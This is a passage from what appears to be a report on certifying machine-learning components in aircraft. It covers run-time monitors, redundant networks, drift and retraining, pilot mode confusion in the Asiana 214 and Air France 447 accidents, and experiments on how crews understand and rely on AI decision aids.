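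Comparing two networks also discards some correct answers. If each network independently misses 1% of signs, the two will disagree on about 2% of signs, and the monitor will block the correct detection. The crew then receives fewer warnings than from a single network, though they can at least learn from an invalid output that the system is not working. The design is better suited to automatic braking, where a false detection could stop the aircraft on a taxiway, than to a warning meant mainly to catch every sign.

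The data requirements place the camera 10 to 16 metres from the sign. In Pai's braking example, the aeroplane covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts, so a detector limited to that range would warn too late. So the case study illustrates well how to build the argument for Level C, but it does not establish whether the finished system would be safe enough to use.

### Where no simple monitor exists

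A monitor for a flight controller can check height, speed and bank angle against fixed limits, but a monitor for a camera has to determine whether the picture contains a runway, a sign or another aircraft, which is the same task the network was installed to do. *Certified Control* states that a monitor can serve as the trusted part only if its check is enough to ensure safety.

Engineers can sometimes find a second source of information, but each has gaps:

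| Learned function | Possible independent check | What the check cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the aircraft | Limits on height, speed, bank and g-force | Poor decisions that stay within the limits |
| Landing guidance from a camera | Position from satellite navigation | Errors while the satellite signal is lost or wrong |
| Detecting other aircraft by camera | Position reports from their transponders | Aircraft without a working transponder |
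| Reading taxiway signs | A map of the airport's signs | New, moved or temporary signs |

In the last three rows, the check often fails in the conditions where the camera would be most useful. An airline might install camera guidance because satellite signals can be jammed. If the monitor relies on the same signals, the system must either switch the guidance off when jamming begins or continue without a monitor. Under F3269, flight without a monitor would be outside the system's coverage.

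Without a second sensor, a monitor can still check whether the network's outputs change plausibly over time. A runway cannot move 200 metres sideways between two images, so a simple program could reject an output that implied it had. The program would still accept a steady error, such as a taxiway that the network misidentifies as a runway throughout the approach. Out-of-distribution detection can flag some unfamiliar images, but it gives no guarantee for those it has not encountered. The second sign network does not solve the problem either, because it uses the same image.

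Designers can then limit what the function is allowed to do. A camera that only adds a warning, while the pilot continues to look for signs, needs less protection than one that steers. One example in F3269 makes the pilot the second backup for a learned autopilot. Whether a safety assessment may rely on the pilot this way depends on evidence about crews, not monitors. A review cited by Christensen and colleagues found that proofs, run-time monitoring and design restrictions each meet only some certification objectives, and that no single method is enough at every level of criticality.

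### Drift after approval

Even when a network is frozen, the conditions around it change. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) distinguishes data drift from concept drift. In data drift, the inputs change, as when airports replace old sign lights with LEDs. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes, as it would if authorities gave an existing sign a new meaning. The paper recommends monitoring inputs and outputs in service and comparing them with a baseline from training. However, it finds that practical guidance for this phase is still vague or leaves the process to developers and operators.

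The network's inputs are easier to monitor than its errors, because an aircraft can record the inputs even if no one knows whether the network was right. To measure errors, someone has to work out afterwards which signs the network missed, perhaps by comparing recordings with an airport map.

The time needed to detect a rise in the error rate depends on how rare the errors are. Consider a fleet that makes 200 flights a day and passes two signs on each, for 400 encounters a day. If the miss rate rises from 0.7% to 2%, the first 1,000 encounters should contain about 20 misses instead of 7. Operators could notice this within three days if they checked every encounter. If the rate doubles from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, they would need about a million encounters, or almost seven years, to see 20 misses instead of 10. Operators can therefore use in-service monitoring to catch a common fault quickly, but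 not to confirm quickly that a very rare failure has stayed that rare.

When monitoring finds a problem, the developers will probably want to retrain the network. They then have a new set of weights, and not all of the old evidence applies to it:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard assessment and safety objectives | Remain valid if the function and its use are unchanged |
| ODD and labelled data | Remain useful, but need revision if the drift revealed a missing condition |
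| Test scores | Apply only to the old weights; the tests must run again |
| Proofs and correction tables | Must be produced again for the new weights |
| Comparison of the flight version with the trained model | Must be repeated |
| Monitor and backup | Mostly remain valid if they do not depend on the network's internal workings |

The last row is a strong argument for run-time assurance. ASTM revised F3269 partly so that manufacturers could upgrade the untrusted function after certification with few changes to the approval. An updated autopilot cannot make the ground-collision monitor's terrain map less accurate, but it can approach the threshold more often or at a higher speed. The manufacturer would therefore have to check that the backup still has time to recover and that false alarms remain acceptable.

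Redundant networks offer less protection against an update. If the developers add the same new images to both training sets, they may fix a weakness the networks share but also teach both the same new mistake. They would have to measure again how often the networks fail together, even if each network's score had improved.

Scores on reused tests tend to be too optimistic, so the developers also need fresh test data for at least the conditions they tried to fix, which are often the rare ones.

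Some statistical evidence can carry over. Whenever the new network is wrong, either the old one was wrong too or the two gave different answers. Therefore

new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement

The developers can measure how often the old and new networks disagree on recordings from service without labelling the recordings. If they have shown that the old network misses fewer than 1% of signs, and the two networks disagree on fewer than 0.1%, the new one misses fewer than 1.1%. Both figures must apply to the same mix of conditions. The method works best for small changes, such as a minor adjustment to the weights. The bound is loosest for the updates that improve the network most, because a retrained network that corrects many old mistakes must often disagree with the old one.

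## How do crews come to misunderstand automation?

Monitors and backups protect against only some of a component's errors, so pilots still need to know what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Experience with conventional autopilots shows that pilots can get this wrong even when the equipment works as intended.

### Mental models and modes

Pilots use their mental model of a system to predict what it will do. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) distinguishes this general knowledge from the situation model, the pilot's picture of what the aeroplane is doing now and where it is heading. A pilot who knows how quickly the aeroplane loses speed, and sees that a speed limit begins ten miles ahead, can estimate what the airspeed should be in a minute and then check the actual airspeed against that estimate.

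Modes make such predictions harder. A mode is a setting that determines which targets the automation follows and how it follows them. With the same altitude and speed selected, an airliner may descend in one mode and stay level in another. Mode awareness means knowing which mode the automation is in and what it will do in that mode. A pilot can read the name of the mode correctly and still not know what the automation will do.

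The cockpit layout adds to the difficulty. Pilots select modes with buttons on one panel, but the active modes appear as abbreviations, such as HOLD or VNAV ALT, on a separate display called the flight mode annunciator.

### How a wrong model forms

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators instead of solving them. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the operator to deal with abnormal conditions. But an operator who seldom controls the process by hand loses practice and has fewer chances to learn how it behaves. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. When it can no longer compensate, the operator has to take over a process already in trouble.

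Sarter and Woods (1993) studied the airline version of this problem for NASA. They examined pilots' experience with the flight management system, the computer that stores the route and can guide the aeroplane along it, and ran an experiment on how well pilots understood it. One chapter is titled "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" With Charles Billings, they later described automation surprises, in which the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected.

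Pilots can form a wrong mental model of the automation from accurate experience. For example, the flight level change mode takes the aeroplane to the altitude the crew has selected. A pilot who has used it only to descend might conclude that "this button makes the aeroplane go down". That rule fits everything the pilot has seen, but it fails the first time the selected altitude is above the aeroplane. If that situation arises on one flight in 200, a pilot has a 61% chance of never having met it after 100 flights on the type.

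The automation can also change modes without anyone selecting a new one, either because the aeroplane has reached a certain altitude or because the pilot has moved another control. A pilot who remembers the last button they pressed can therefore be wrong about the current mode, and the aeroplane's movement may not reveal the error. For example, two vertical modes may hold the same altitude in cruise and differ only when the aeroplane starts to descend.

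Training does not always fill these gaps. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, a presentation on Boeing's research, reported that courses for pilots moving to a new aeroplane covered basic operation of the automation but little about why a mode exists or when to use it. Airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job. That is difficult when there is no teacher on board, the displays give too little feedback and the system is so complex that its behaviour seems inconsistent. Pilots end up with a few procedures that work but no framework for reasoning about an unfamiliar case. Sometimes the manual is also incomplete. The Boeing 737 MAX manuals did not explain the function that pushed the aircraft's nose down in two fatal accidents.

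A pilot's wrong mental model of the automation tends to persist. Mumaw and colleagues describe monitoring as "sense making", in which expectations determine what pilots look at and how they interpret it. A pilot who is sure that the automation is holding the speed has less reason to look at the speed.

### Twenty pilots and a descent that did not start

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tested this in a simulator study published in 2007. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew for an hour while equipment recorded where they looked. In Mumaw's earlier outline of what appears to be the same experiment, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles, and the second pilot acted as an experimenter.

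Air traffic control changed the runway, the cruising altitude and the speed and altitude limits, and took the aeroplane off its programmed route. After each change, the pilot had to put the automation back into a suitable mode. The researchers also falsified the mode display a few times to see whether anyone would notice. After the flight, they tested the pilots' knowledge of the modes.

The pilots looked at basic flight data, such as airspeed and altitude, far more than at the mode displays. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, and they often missed automatic mode changes. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman) gives the counts for one event. The aeroplane was cruising in VNAV ALT, a mode that holds the current altitude. It would not begin its planned descent unless the pilot changed to VNAV PTH, which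 follows the stored descent path.

| What the pilot did | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Had the correct mode before the descent point | 4 |
| Looked at the wrong mode but did not change it | 9 |
| Neither changed the mode nor, apparently, looked at it | 7 |

Sixteen of the twenty pilots (80%) therefore missed the problem. With so few pilots, the true share could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. More than half of those sixteen had looked directly at the wrong mode. They may have overlooked the difference between two similar abbreviations, or read the abbreviation correctly without knowing what it meant for the descent. Many were surprised when the aeroplane stayed level and could not explain why. Similarly, for the other planted problems, very few of the pilots who looked at the wrong information went on to correct it.

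This is strong evidence that experienced pilots can look at a mode without understanding its consequences, but it does not show how often dangerous mode errors occur in service. The researchers chose events that were hard to handle, and no second pilot was there to help. A late descent is also usually a nuisance that the crew can fix once they notice it. The results from the falsified displays are harder still to interpret, because a pilot who ignores a false label and watches the aeroplane's actual speed and altitude may be flying safely.

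### Would it help to look more?

Later eye-tracking studies make it doubtful that pilots could avoid these errors simply by looking at the right displays more often. Mumaw and colleagues reviewed several of these studies. In one, twenty Airbus A320 pilots flew an approach by hand, and the four who flew it best spent more time than the others looking at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the nose is up or down and whether the wings are level. In another, ten Boeing 737 pilots used autopilot on an approach they should have abandoned. The five who continued had spent more time looking at the attitude indicator than the five who abandoned the approach.

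A third study put twelve crews through an unexpected go-around, in which the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away. In the six crews that managed it best, the monitoring pilot spent 19% of the time looking at airspeed, compared with less than 12% in the other six. None of the three studies repeated the 2007 test with a wrong mode, so they neither confirm nor contradict its count, but they suggest that where pilots should look depends on the task. Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues found more direct evidence of this in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*. Successful pilots shifted their attention between displays to suit each challenge, and the researchers question how far instructors can teach a fixed pattern of looking.

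A second pilot may help less than one would hope, because two pilots who look at the same things will tend to miss the same information. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (2017), an eye-tracking study of 17 Boeing 737 crews, reports that the monitoring pilot's attention shifted in parallel with the flying pilot's.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall just before the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* gives this sequence:

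1. The aeroplane was well above the normal approach path five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change.
2. The altitude selected on the panel was above the aeroplane, so the automation began a climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This caused the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep the chosen speed, to change to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.
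4. The pilot lowered the nose. Neither the two pilots at the controls nor a third who was observing noticed the change to HOLD.
5. At 500 feet, the speed was a correct 137 knots but falling quickly. The engines were still at idle, and the aeroplane was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700.
6. At about 200 feet, the crew realised that they were too low and too slow. They did not begin a go-around until they were below 100 feet, when the aeroplane could no longer climb away.

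The pilot had relied on the autothrottle to keep the speed at 137 knots, according to ABC7 News' *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash*. Three seconds before impact, the speed was 103 knots. The word HOLD on the mode display could have corrected the pilot's belief, but only if the pilot knew what it meant. Noticing the falling airspeed required no knowledge of modes. The thrust levers were also at idle, and three and then four of the lights beside the runway were red, indicating that the aeroplane was too low. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring of airspeed to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

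HOLD was meant to save pilots a task. Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, explains that pilots of older aeroplanes had to disengage the autothrottle to change power temporarily. With HOLD, a pilot can override the autothrottle by moving the levers. But the design also created an indirect mode change, because moving a lever now affected whether the automation would protect the speed later. *Operational Factors*, the NTSB's slides for its public meeting on the accident, adds that the pilot did not call out the switch to flight level change, so the monitoring pilot lost one chance to question it.

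It was no more obvious how to get the autothrottle to control speed again. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that switching off both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, would have done it. William Bramble, another NTSB investigator, told the board that a properly re-engaged autothrottle would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the accident.

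How much the design contributed is disputed. The NTSB mainly blamed the crew's handling of the descent, but it said the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot also contributed, and that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described it inadequately. Boeing disagreed, citing more than 200 million flight hours and 55 million safe landings with the system, according to Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*. Cox noted that Boeing's wide-body aeroplanes had used the same logic since the early 1980s.

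Those figures show that the design rarely leads to a crash, but not that pilots understand it. A pilot who misunderstands HOLD can still land safely for a whole career by watching the airspeed. An Asiana instructor knew of at least three other cases in which the autothrottle logic had confused pilots, and other airlines told the board that crews did not understand HOLD well. Lowy and Mendoza (2014) reported for the Associated Press that regulators had raised concerns with Boeing before the accident.

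Later accounts describe the pilot's state of mind in more detail than the NTSB's statement of probable cause. Informa Markets, an events and publishing company, attributes the pilot's expectation to his previous experience flying an Airbus, and reports that experienced 777 pilots called this situation the "FLCH trap" (FLCH stands for flight level change). The explanation is plausible because the pilot was an A320 captain with only 33 hours on the 777. But the monitoring pilot had 3,200 hours on the type and also missed the change, so unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation.

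### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The French investigation bureau, BEA (2012), reconstructed the flight from its recorders, which were recovered almost two years later. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, disconnected the autopilot and changed the flight controls from "normal law" to "alternate law". This form of alternate law does not protect against a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. In normal law, the computers stop the pilot from raising the nose far enough to cause one.

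| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot flying takes control and raises the nose; a stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The monitoring pilot says that they have lost the speeds and mentions alternate law |
| 31 seconds | The left display shows a correct airspeed again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously; the pilot flying applies full power and keeps raising the nose |
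| About 1 minute | The displayed speeds agree again; the aeroplane reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns from a rest break as the aeroplane falls at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end |

The BEA inferred from what the pilots did and said that they probably never understood that they had simply lost their airspeed readings, and never recognised the stall. The pilot flying may have thought the aeroplane was going too fast. He said he had the impression of speed, and he reduced power to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may also have shared a common belief that the aeroplane could not stall, which is roughly right in normal law. His colleague had read out "alternate law", but neither pilot seems to have grasped that a stall warning now had to be taken seriously. Similarly, the pilots in the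 747 study who read VNAV ALT and waited for a descent seem to have read the mode without grasping what it meant.

The stall warning was the cue that could have corrected them. It sounded without a break for 54 seconds, and the aeroplane shook as it approached the stall. The altitude and the high nose position were also visible. But several other cues pointed the wrong way:

- No message told the crew that the computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of autothrust, and showed a maximum speed but no minimum.
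- The flight director's guidance bars disappeared and came back several times. As the continuous stall warning began, they were calling for a slight nose-up input, because they had returned in a mode that aimed for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thought that their return made them more credible.
- The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the measurement on which the warning depends. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the measurement became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

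The last of these could teach a pilot exactly the wrong lesson, though by then recovery was already very difficult.

The BEA did not consider the crew's reaction to the first stall warning unusual. In earlier cases of lost airspeed readings, almost every crew that heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. Pilots had practised stalls at low altitude, expecting the warning, and these two copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Before the accident, the safety assessment had classified the loss of airspeed readings as major, on the assumption that pilots would steady the aeroplane and quickly find the right procedure. The BEA found that the accident did not support that assumption.

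### How often do crews make and correct such errors?

Studying accidents shows how misunderstandings develop, but it misses the flights on which the crew noticed in time. The FAA's 2013 report *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* drew on normal operations as well as accidents and incidents. It found that crews were still confusing autopilot modes and making errors in programming the flight management system, and that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and hesitated to intervene. It also found that pilots frequently deal with risks before they cause harm, and that the aviation system is designed to depend on this.

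The newer evidence is mostly qualitative. Mumaw and colleagues say that monitoring often fails but that most failures are minor. Mumaw and Billman report that an industry team studied 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost track of the aeroplane's state, and that in every one the crew's attention had already moved away from the flight path. The team chose these events because awareness had failed, so the sample cannot show how often distracted crews recover.

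Two airlines can have the same low rate of serious incidents even if crews at one misunderstand the automation far more often. Suppose crews at one airline fail to notice that the automation is in the wrong mode on one flight in 10, and then fail to correct it in time in one of every 100,000 such cases. At another, crews miss a wrong mode on one flight in 1,000 and fail to correct it in time in one of every 1,000 such cases. Both airlines would have one serious incident per million flights, but a manufacturer planning to rely on crews to catch a new component's errors would need to know which situation applied.

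Crew reports may not supply the missing numbers. In the earlier airspeed failures that the BEA studied, crews repeatedly failed to apply the official procedure, but the aeroplanes stayed close to their intended paths. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities took the small deviations as a sign that the procedure was containing the risk. Crews' reports were often imprecise, and in some cases only later analysis of the recorded data revealed the safety problem.

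### What carries over to learned components

Pilots will bring the same habits of attention to a learned component, so they will check it less if they expect it to work. They may also look at a confidence score or a warning without knowing what it implies for the next minute of flight, as nine of the 747 pilots did with VNAV ALT.

Some of the safeguards designed for learned components would create new modes. When a run-time monitor disconnects a learned autopilot and engages the backup, the aeroplane changes mode although no pilot has selected anything. The crew must notice the change and know what the backup will do, for example whether it will follow the planned route or only climb. They could also miss the change back to the learned autopilot.

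Redundancy raises a similar problem. The sign reader with two networks marks its output as invalid whenever the networks disagree, so the output could disappear and return during a single approach to a sign. The BEA's account of the flight director suggests that a crew might trust the output more because it has returned, although its return shows only that the networks agree again.

The usual remedy for mode confusion, teaching pilots what each mode does, may not work for learned components. HOLD was confusing, but an instructor can explain it in one sentence: when the display shows HOLD, the autothrottle will not maintain your speed. Boeing knew the conditions in which the mode engages and could put them in a manual, and an airline can have pilots practise them in a simulator. A learned component may behave differently on either side of a boundary that its developers have never found, in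 which case instructors cannot explain the change to pilots and designers cannot add a display label for it.

Developers can tell the crew about some of a component's limits. If the operational design domain excludes night, a display can show that the component is unavailable after dark, and the pilot can treat this much like an ordinary mode. This works for limits that the developers know about and the aeroplane can measure, but it won't warn the crew about the sign detector's weakness in low sun if low sun is within its domain and nobody has measured its effect.

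Pilots are unlikely to discover that weakness for themselves. At the detector's overall miss rate of about 0.7%, a pilot has about an even chance of seeing no misses in 100 encounters. A pilot who has seen one miss cannot tell whether the sun, the worn paint or the viewing angle caused it. Airlines could pool reports from many crews and look for a pattern, but crews can report only the missed signs that they notice themselves.

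An update can then invalidate what pilots have learned from experience. Cox could point out that the autothrottle logic had stayed the same for about thirty years, so a pilot who learned it on one Boeing could apply that knowledge on the next. A retrained detector, however, might handle low sun well but start to miss signs in rain. Pilots would still take extra care at sunset, as they had learned to, but would have no reason to do so in rain.

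## How can a crew's understanding of an AI system be measured and improved?

A manufacturer that wants to rely on pilots' understanding of a learned component needs a way to teach and test that understanding. Researchers have tried manuals, practice, explanations and confidence displays, mostly in sessions of two hours or less. Many of their tests measure something related to understanding, such as trust or workload, and few check whether people can predict what the system will do.

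### Trust, attention and prediction

Questionnaires, in which participants rate how much they trusted the system after a session, are the easiest measure to use. But what people report is only loosely related to what they do. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 psychology students steered a simulated ship with help from an automated adviser. The correlation between a student's trust in the adviser and how often the student followed it was 0.45, so trust accounted for only about a fifth (0.45 squared) of the variance in how often students followed the adviser.

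A single trust rating also averages over situations that the user may tell apart. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic controllers, describes trust as something that controllers keep adjusting to local circumstances as they gain and share experience. A pilot might rightly trust a sign detector at noon and distrust it at sunset, and a rating of four out of seven would not describe the pilot's trust at either time.

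To make a concept map, participants draw the parts of a system and the links between them, and researchers compare the drawing with an expert's. The comparison could show whether a pilot knows that the sign detector needs six detections in twelve images before it gives a warning. But if nobody has measured whether low sun makes the network fail, the expert's map would leave that effect out too, so the comparison would not show whether the pilot knows about it.

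Researchers can test prediction more directly by freezing a simulation at a moment the participant cannot foresee and asking what is happening and what will happen next. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The result depends on which moments the researchers choose, because the sign detector in the earlier examples misses only about 0.7% of signs, and a pilot who always predicts success will be right about 99.3% of the time. A useful test therefore has to include a much higher proportion of failures than pilots would meet in service, and researchers can design one only if the developers have found out when the detector fails.

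Eye tracking records where pilots look, but this can reveal little about what they understand, as with the nine 747 pilots who looked at the wrong mode and left it unchanged. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* tries to infer trust from the body's signals and from behaviour during the task. This could avoid interrupting people with questions, but it would still measure trust rather than understanding.

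The measure closest to safety is reliance, or what people do with the system's advice. Researchers have to count right and wrong advice separately. Suppose a system gives two crews 1,000 recommendations each, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating, out of 7 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Correct recommendations followed, out of 980 | 980 | 966 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 2 | 16 |
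| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 982 | 982 |

Both crews decide correctly 98.2% of the time. Crew A reports more trust in the system, but it accepts 18 of the system's 20 wrong recommendations, while crew B accepts four. If accepting a wrong recommendation can put the aircraft on an occupied runway, and rejecting a right one delays the flight by only a few minutes, crew B is much safer.

Comparing how often people follow a system with how often it is right can also mislead. The ship adviser recommended the correct turn 87.5% of the time. A student who followed a random 87.5% of its recommendations would match that figure, but would also follow 87.5% of the wrong ones. If rejecting a recommended turn means turning the other way, this student would choose correctly in about 78% of encounters (0.875² + 0.125²), compared with 87.5% for a student who always followed the adviser.

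Measuring reliance does not show why a person accepted or rejected advice. A pilot who checks every taxiway sign by eye will catch the detector's misses without understanding the detector. But when the pilot is too busy to check every sign, it would help to know when checking matters most.

### A six-page card or a practice round

A model card is a short document describing what a model does, how it works and where it is weak. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, tested whether a model card helps people work with an AI agent. They recruited 60 university students and faculty members aged 18 to 39, selecting people with video game experience rather than pilots.

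Each participant flew a simulated surveillance aircraft while the agent flew another. In four-minute rounds, the two had to find targets, decide which were hostile and identify the hostile ones' weapons. To identify a weapon, an aircraft had to fly within its range, and the agent's aircraft could withstand more damage than the participant's. Participants could leave the agent in automatic mode, set its priorities or send it to a particular point.

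Twenty people read a six-page card about the agent, twenty flew a practice round with it, and twenty learned only its purpose and the commands. All then flew four rounds, which the researchers paused 12 times in total to ask SAGAT questions about the aircraft's current positions and condition. At the end, participants took a separate quiz in which they predicted what the agent would do in three situations. They also rated their workload and trust.

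| | Card | Practice round | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mission score | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Quiz score, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

The groups' mission scores and quiz scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The group with neither card nor practice averaged 1.5 out of 3 on the quiz, which is what guessing would give if each question had two possible answers, as at least one did. The other groups scored only slightly higher. But with three questions and twenty people per group, the study could have detected only a large benefit, so the result does not rule out a smaller one.

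One quiz question tested the agent's rule for choosing where to search. The agent favoured the quarter of the map with the most unknown targets, but only if that quarter had at least seven more than any other. In the question, the lead was six. Although the card described the agent's decision rules, only 45% of its readers answered correctly, compared with 30% of people who had neither read it nor practised. Most participants found the agent's formulas too complex to use while flying.

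The card and the practice round did change how people played. Both groups were quicker than the others to give the agent the dangerous job of identifying weapons, though the others moved towards the same strategy in later rounds. Many card readers then went too far and left all the risk to the agent, so they missed the bonus for finishing early. People who had practised were more willing to use the automatic mode, but they reported more effort and frustration. Eight card readers said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read.

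Prior knowledge of AI did not reliably help either. Among people who had read the card or practised, those with machine-learning experience scored 1.45 on the quiz and the rest scored 2.11. Bowers and colleagues suspect that the experts expected this agent to behave like others they knew. Some non-experts instead wrongly assumed that every machine-learning system keeps learning as it is used.

The agent followed written rules, so its designers could say exactly what it would do in each situation. The developers of a neural network could write a card about its purpose, training data and test scores, but they could not include a rule like the one about seven targets. The experiment therefore shows how hard it is to teach people how a system works, even when its designers fully understand it.

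### AdaptiveCoPilot

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveCoPilot*, studied eight licensed pilots: five recreational pilots, two fighter pilots and instructors, and one Black Hawk helicopter pilot. Each pilot completed nine procedures from a Black Hawk preflight checklist in virtual reality under three conditions. One of the conditions provided only the checklist and a display for correcting errors. Another added guidance in a randomly chosen form (text, speech or a ghostly hand pointing at the next control).

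In the third condition, a language model chose the form and amount of guidance. It used a sensor on the pilot's forehead that estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. A classifier turned the readings into estimates of whether the pilot's memory, attention and perception were underloaded, overloaded or in the best range.

The adaptive guidance kept working memory in the best range more often than random guidance or the checklist alone. It made no difference to attention. For perception, it did better than the checklist alone but worse than random guidance. These comparisons probably look more certain than they are, because they rest on long streams of readings from a few pilots, and two pilots' sensor data were partly unusable.

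Pilots made about 36% fewer errors with the checklist alone than with the adaptive guidance. Wen and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have made pilots complacent. They report in the abstract that pilots finished faster with the guidance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In interviews, pilots praised the system. One said it "knew exactly when to give me the next step", and that with the checklist alone they had often been unsure whether they were doing things correctly. A trial that relied only on interviews would have missed the increase in errors.

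The researchers measured pilots' workload and performance but not their understanding of the system. They did not ask pilots to predict what the guidance would do, although they recognise that unexpected changes may confuse people. Pilots cannot see the brain reading that makes the system switch from speech to text, so they may find the switches especially hard to predict.

### Airline pilots and a plausible airport

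*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. All but two were first officers, and they had a median of 2,500 flight hours. The pilots flew a simulated Airbus A320 and had to choose an alternative airport in three situations: an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of their destination.

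Eight pilots used a version of the aid that recommended up to three airports. Another eight saw only hints, which highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. Eight more had hints in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency. The last eight had the same airport information without AI.

In the first two situations, the aid's main recommendation was reasonable, and nearly every pilot chose it, with or without AI. After the engine failure, pilots using the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than pilots without AI. These two situations alone would have suggested that the recommendations were clearly beneficial.

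In the third situation, Hamburg had closed and the aid recommended Hanover. This was plausible, because Hanover is Hamburg's usual alternate, but many other aircraft would be going there too and the aid did not consider traffic. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking of the traffic:

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 |
| Hints only | 4 |
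| Hints, then recommendations | 3 |
| Recommendations only | 6 |

Only the difference between recommendations alone and no AI was statistically significant. With eight pilots per group, the size of that difference is very uncertain, and the experiment was too small to show whether the hints made things better or worse. The hints did influence some pilots. Several found it hard to ignore a red highlight for a slightly wet runway, even though they considered the runway safe.

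Before the flights, the researchers told the pilots that the aid ignored anything missing from its table. The table had no column for traffic, so the pilots had enough information to foresee this error. Six of eight still followed the recommendation, which suggests that pilots who are told about a limitation in a briefing may not think of it when they need to. The two pilots in that group who thought of the traffic had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options.

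This is the strongest of the cockpit experiments because it used working airline pilots and included a planted error they could have caught. Its limits are that the aid used a hand-tuned formula rather than a trained model, and the pilots had only one misleading recommendation to catch.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Designers often add an explanation or a confidence score to help people judge when to rely on a system. In the interviews, Zhang and colleagues found that pilots mostly wanted a simpler kind of information, which was exactly what the aid had counted. Seventeen asked about this, for example whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, while only three asked why the aid had recommended a particular airport.

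The ship experiments also support giving a simple explanation in advance. In an earlier study, the adviser sometimes recommended turning left, against the usual rule of passing behind the other ship, and students followed this advice only 48% of the time when it was correct. Pharmer's team changed the adviser to take the rule into account and told students that it did. Students then followed correct left-turn advice 61% of the time. They also followed wrong advice less often, 68% of the time instead of 85%.

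Calibrated reliance requires both of these improvements. But the team compared two separate experiments and had changed both the adviser and its description, so the new description may not account for all of the improvement.

In a second experiment, with 56 students, half saw the adviser's confidence beside each recommendation. These students followed the advice 75% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. They followed wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 51%, so they did slightly worse. None of these differences was statistically significant.

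The confidence score may have been part of the problem. The adviser was always right on easy problems and right on only 59% of difficult ones, but its displayed confidence ranged only from 80% down to 65%. A student who took the score literally would have trusted the adviser too little on easy problems and too much on difficult ones. Overall, students already followed the adviser less on difficult problems (64% of the time) than on easy ones (81%). The experiment therefore shows that this display added little, but a more accurate one might still help.

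The wider evidence is mixed. Pharmer and colleagues cite a combined analysis of earlier experiments, which found that more information about the automation greatly improved accuracy. Zhang's team reports that accurate confidence scores have repeatedly helped people rely on AI appropriately, but that explanations often lead to blind trust, even among experts. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance. Both can be harmful. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives the example of a drone pilot who loses the aircraft by dismissing a real jamming alert, or abandons a mission because of a false one.

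Explanations probably help most when the user can check them. If the sign detector draws a box around what it found, the pilot can look there and see whether there is a sign. The pilot can't check a score of 91% this way. Neither the box nor the score helps when the detector misses a sign, because it produces no output to explain.

Another approach is for the system to wait for people to make their own decision before it shows its recommendation. Zhang's team reports that people rely less on wrong advice when a system does this, but that they dislike using such a system. Several pilots in the experiment suggested it anyway. One compared it to a captain who holds back an opinion so that the first officer will speak freely.

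### Practising with failures and reviewing the flight

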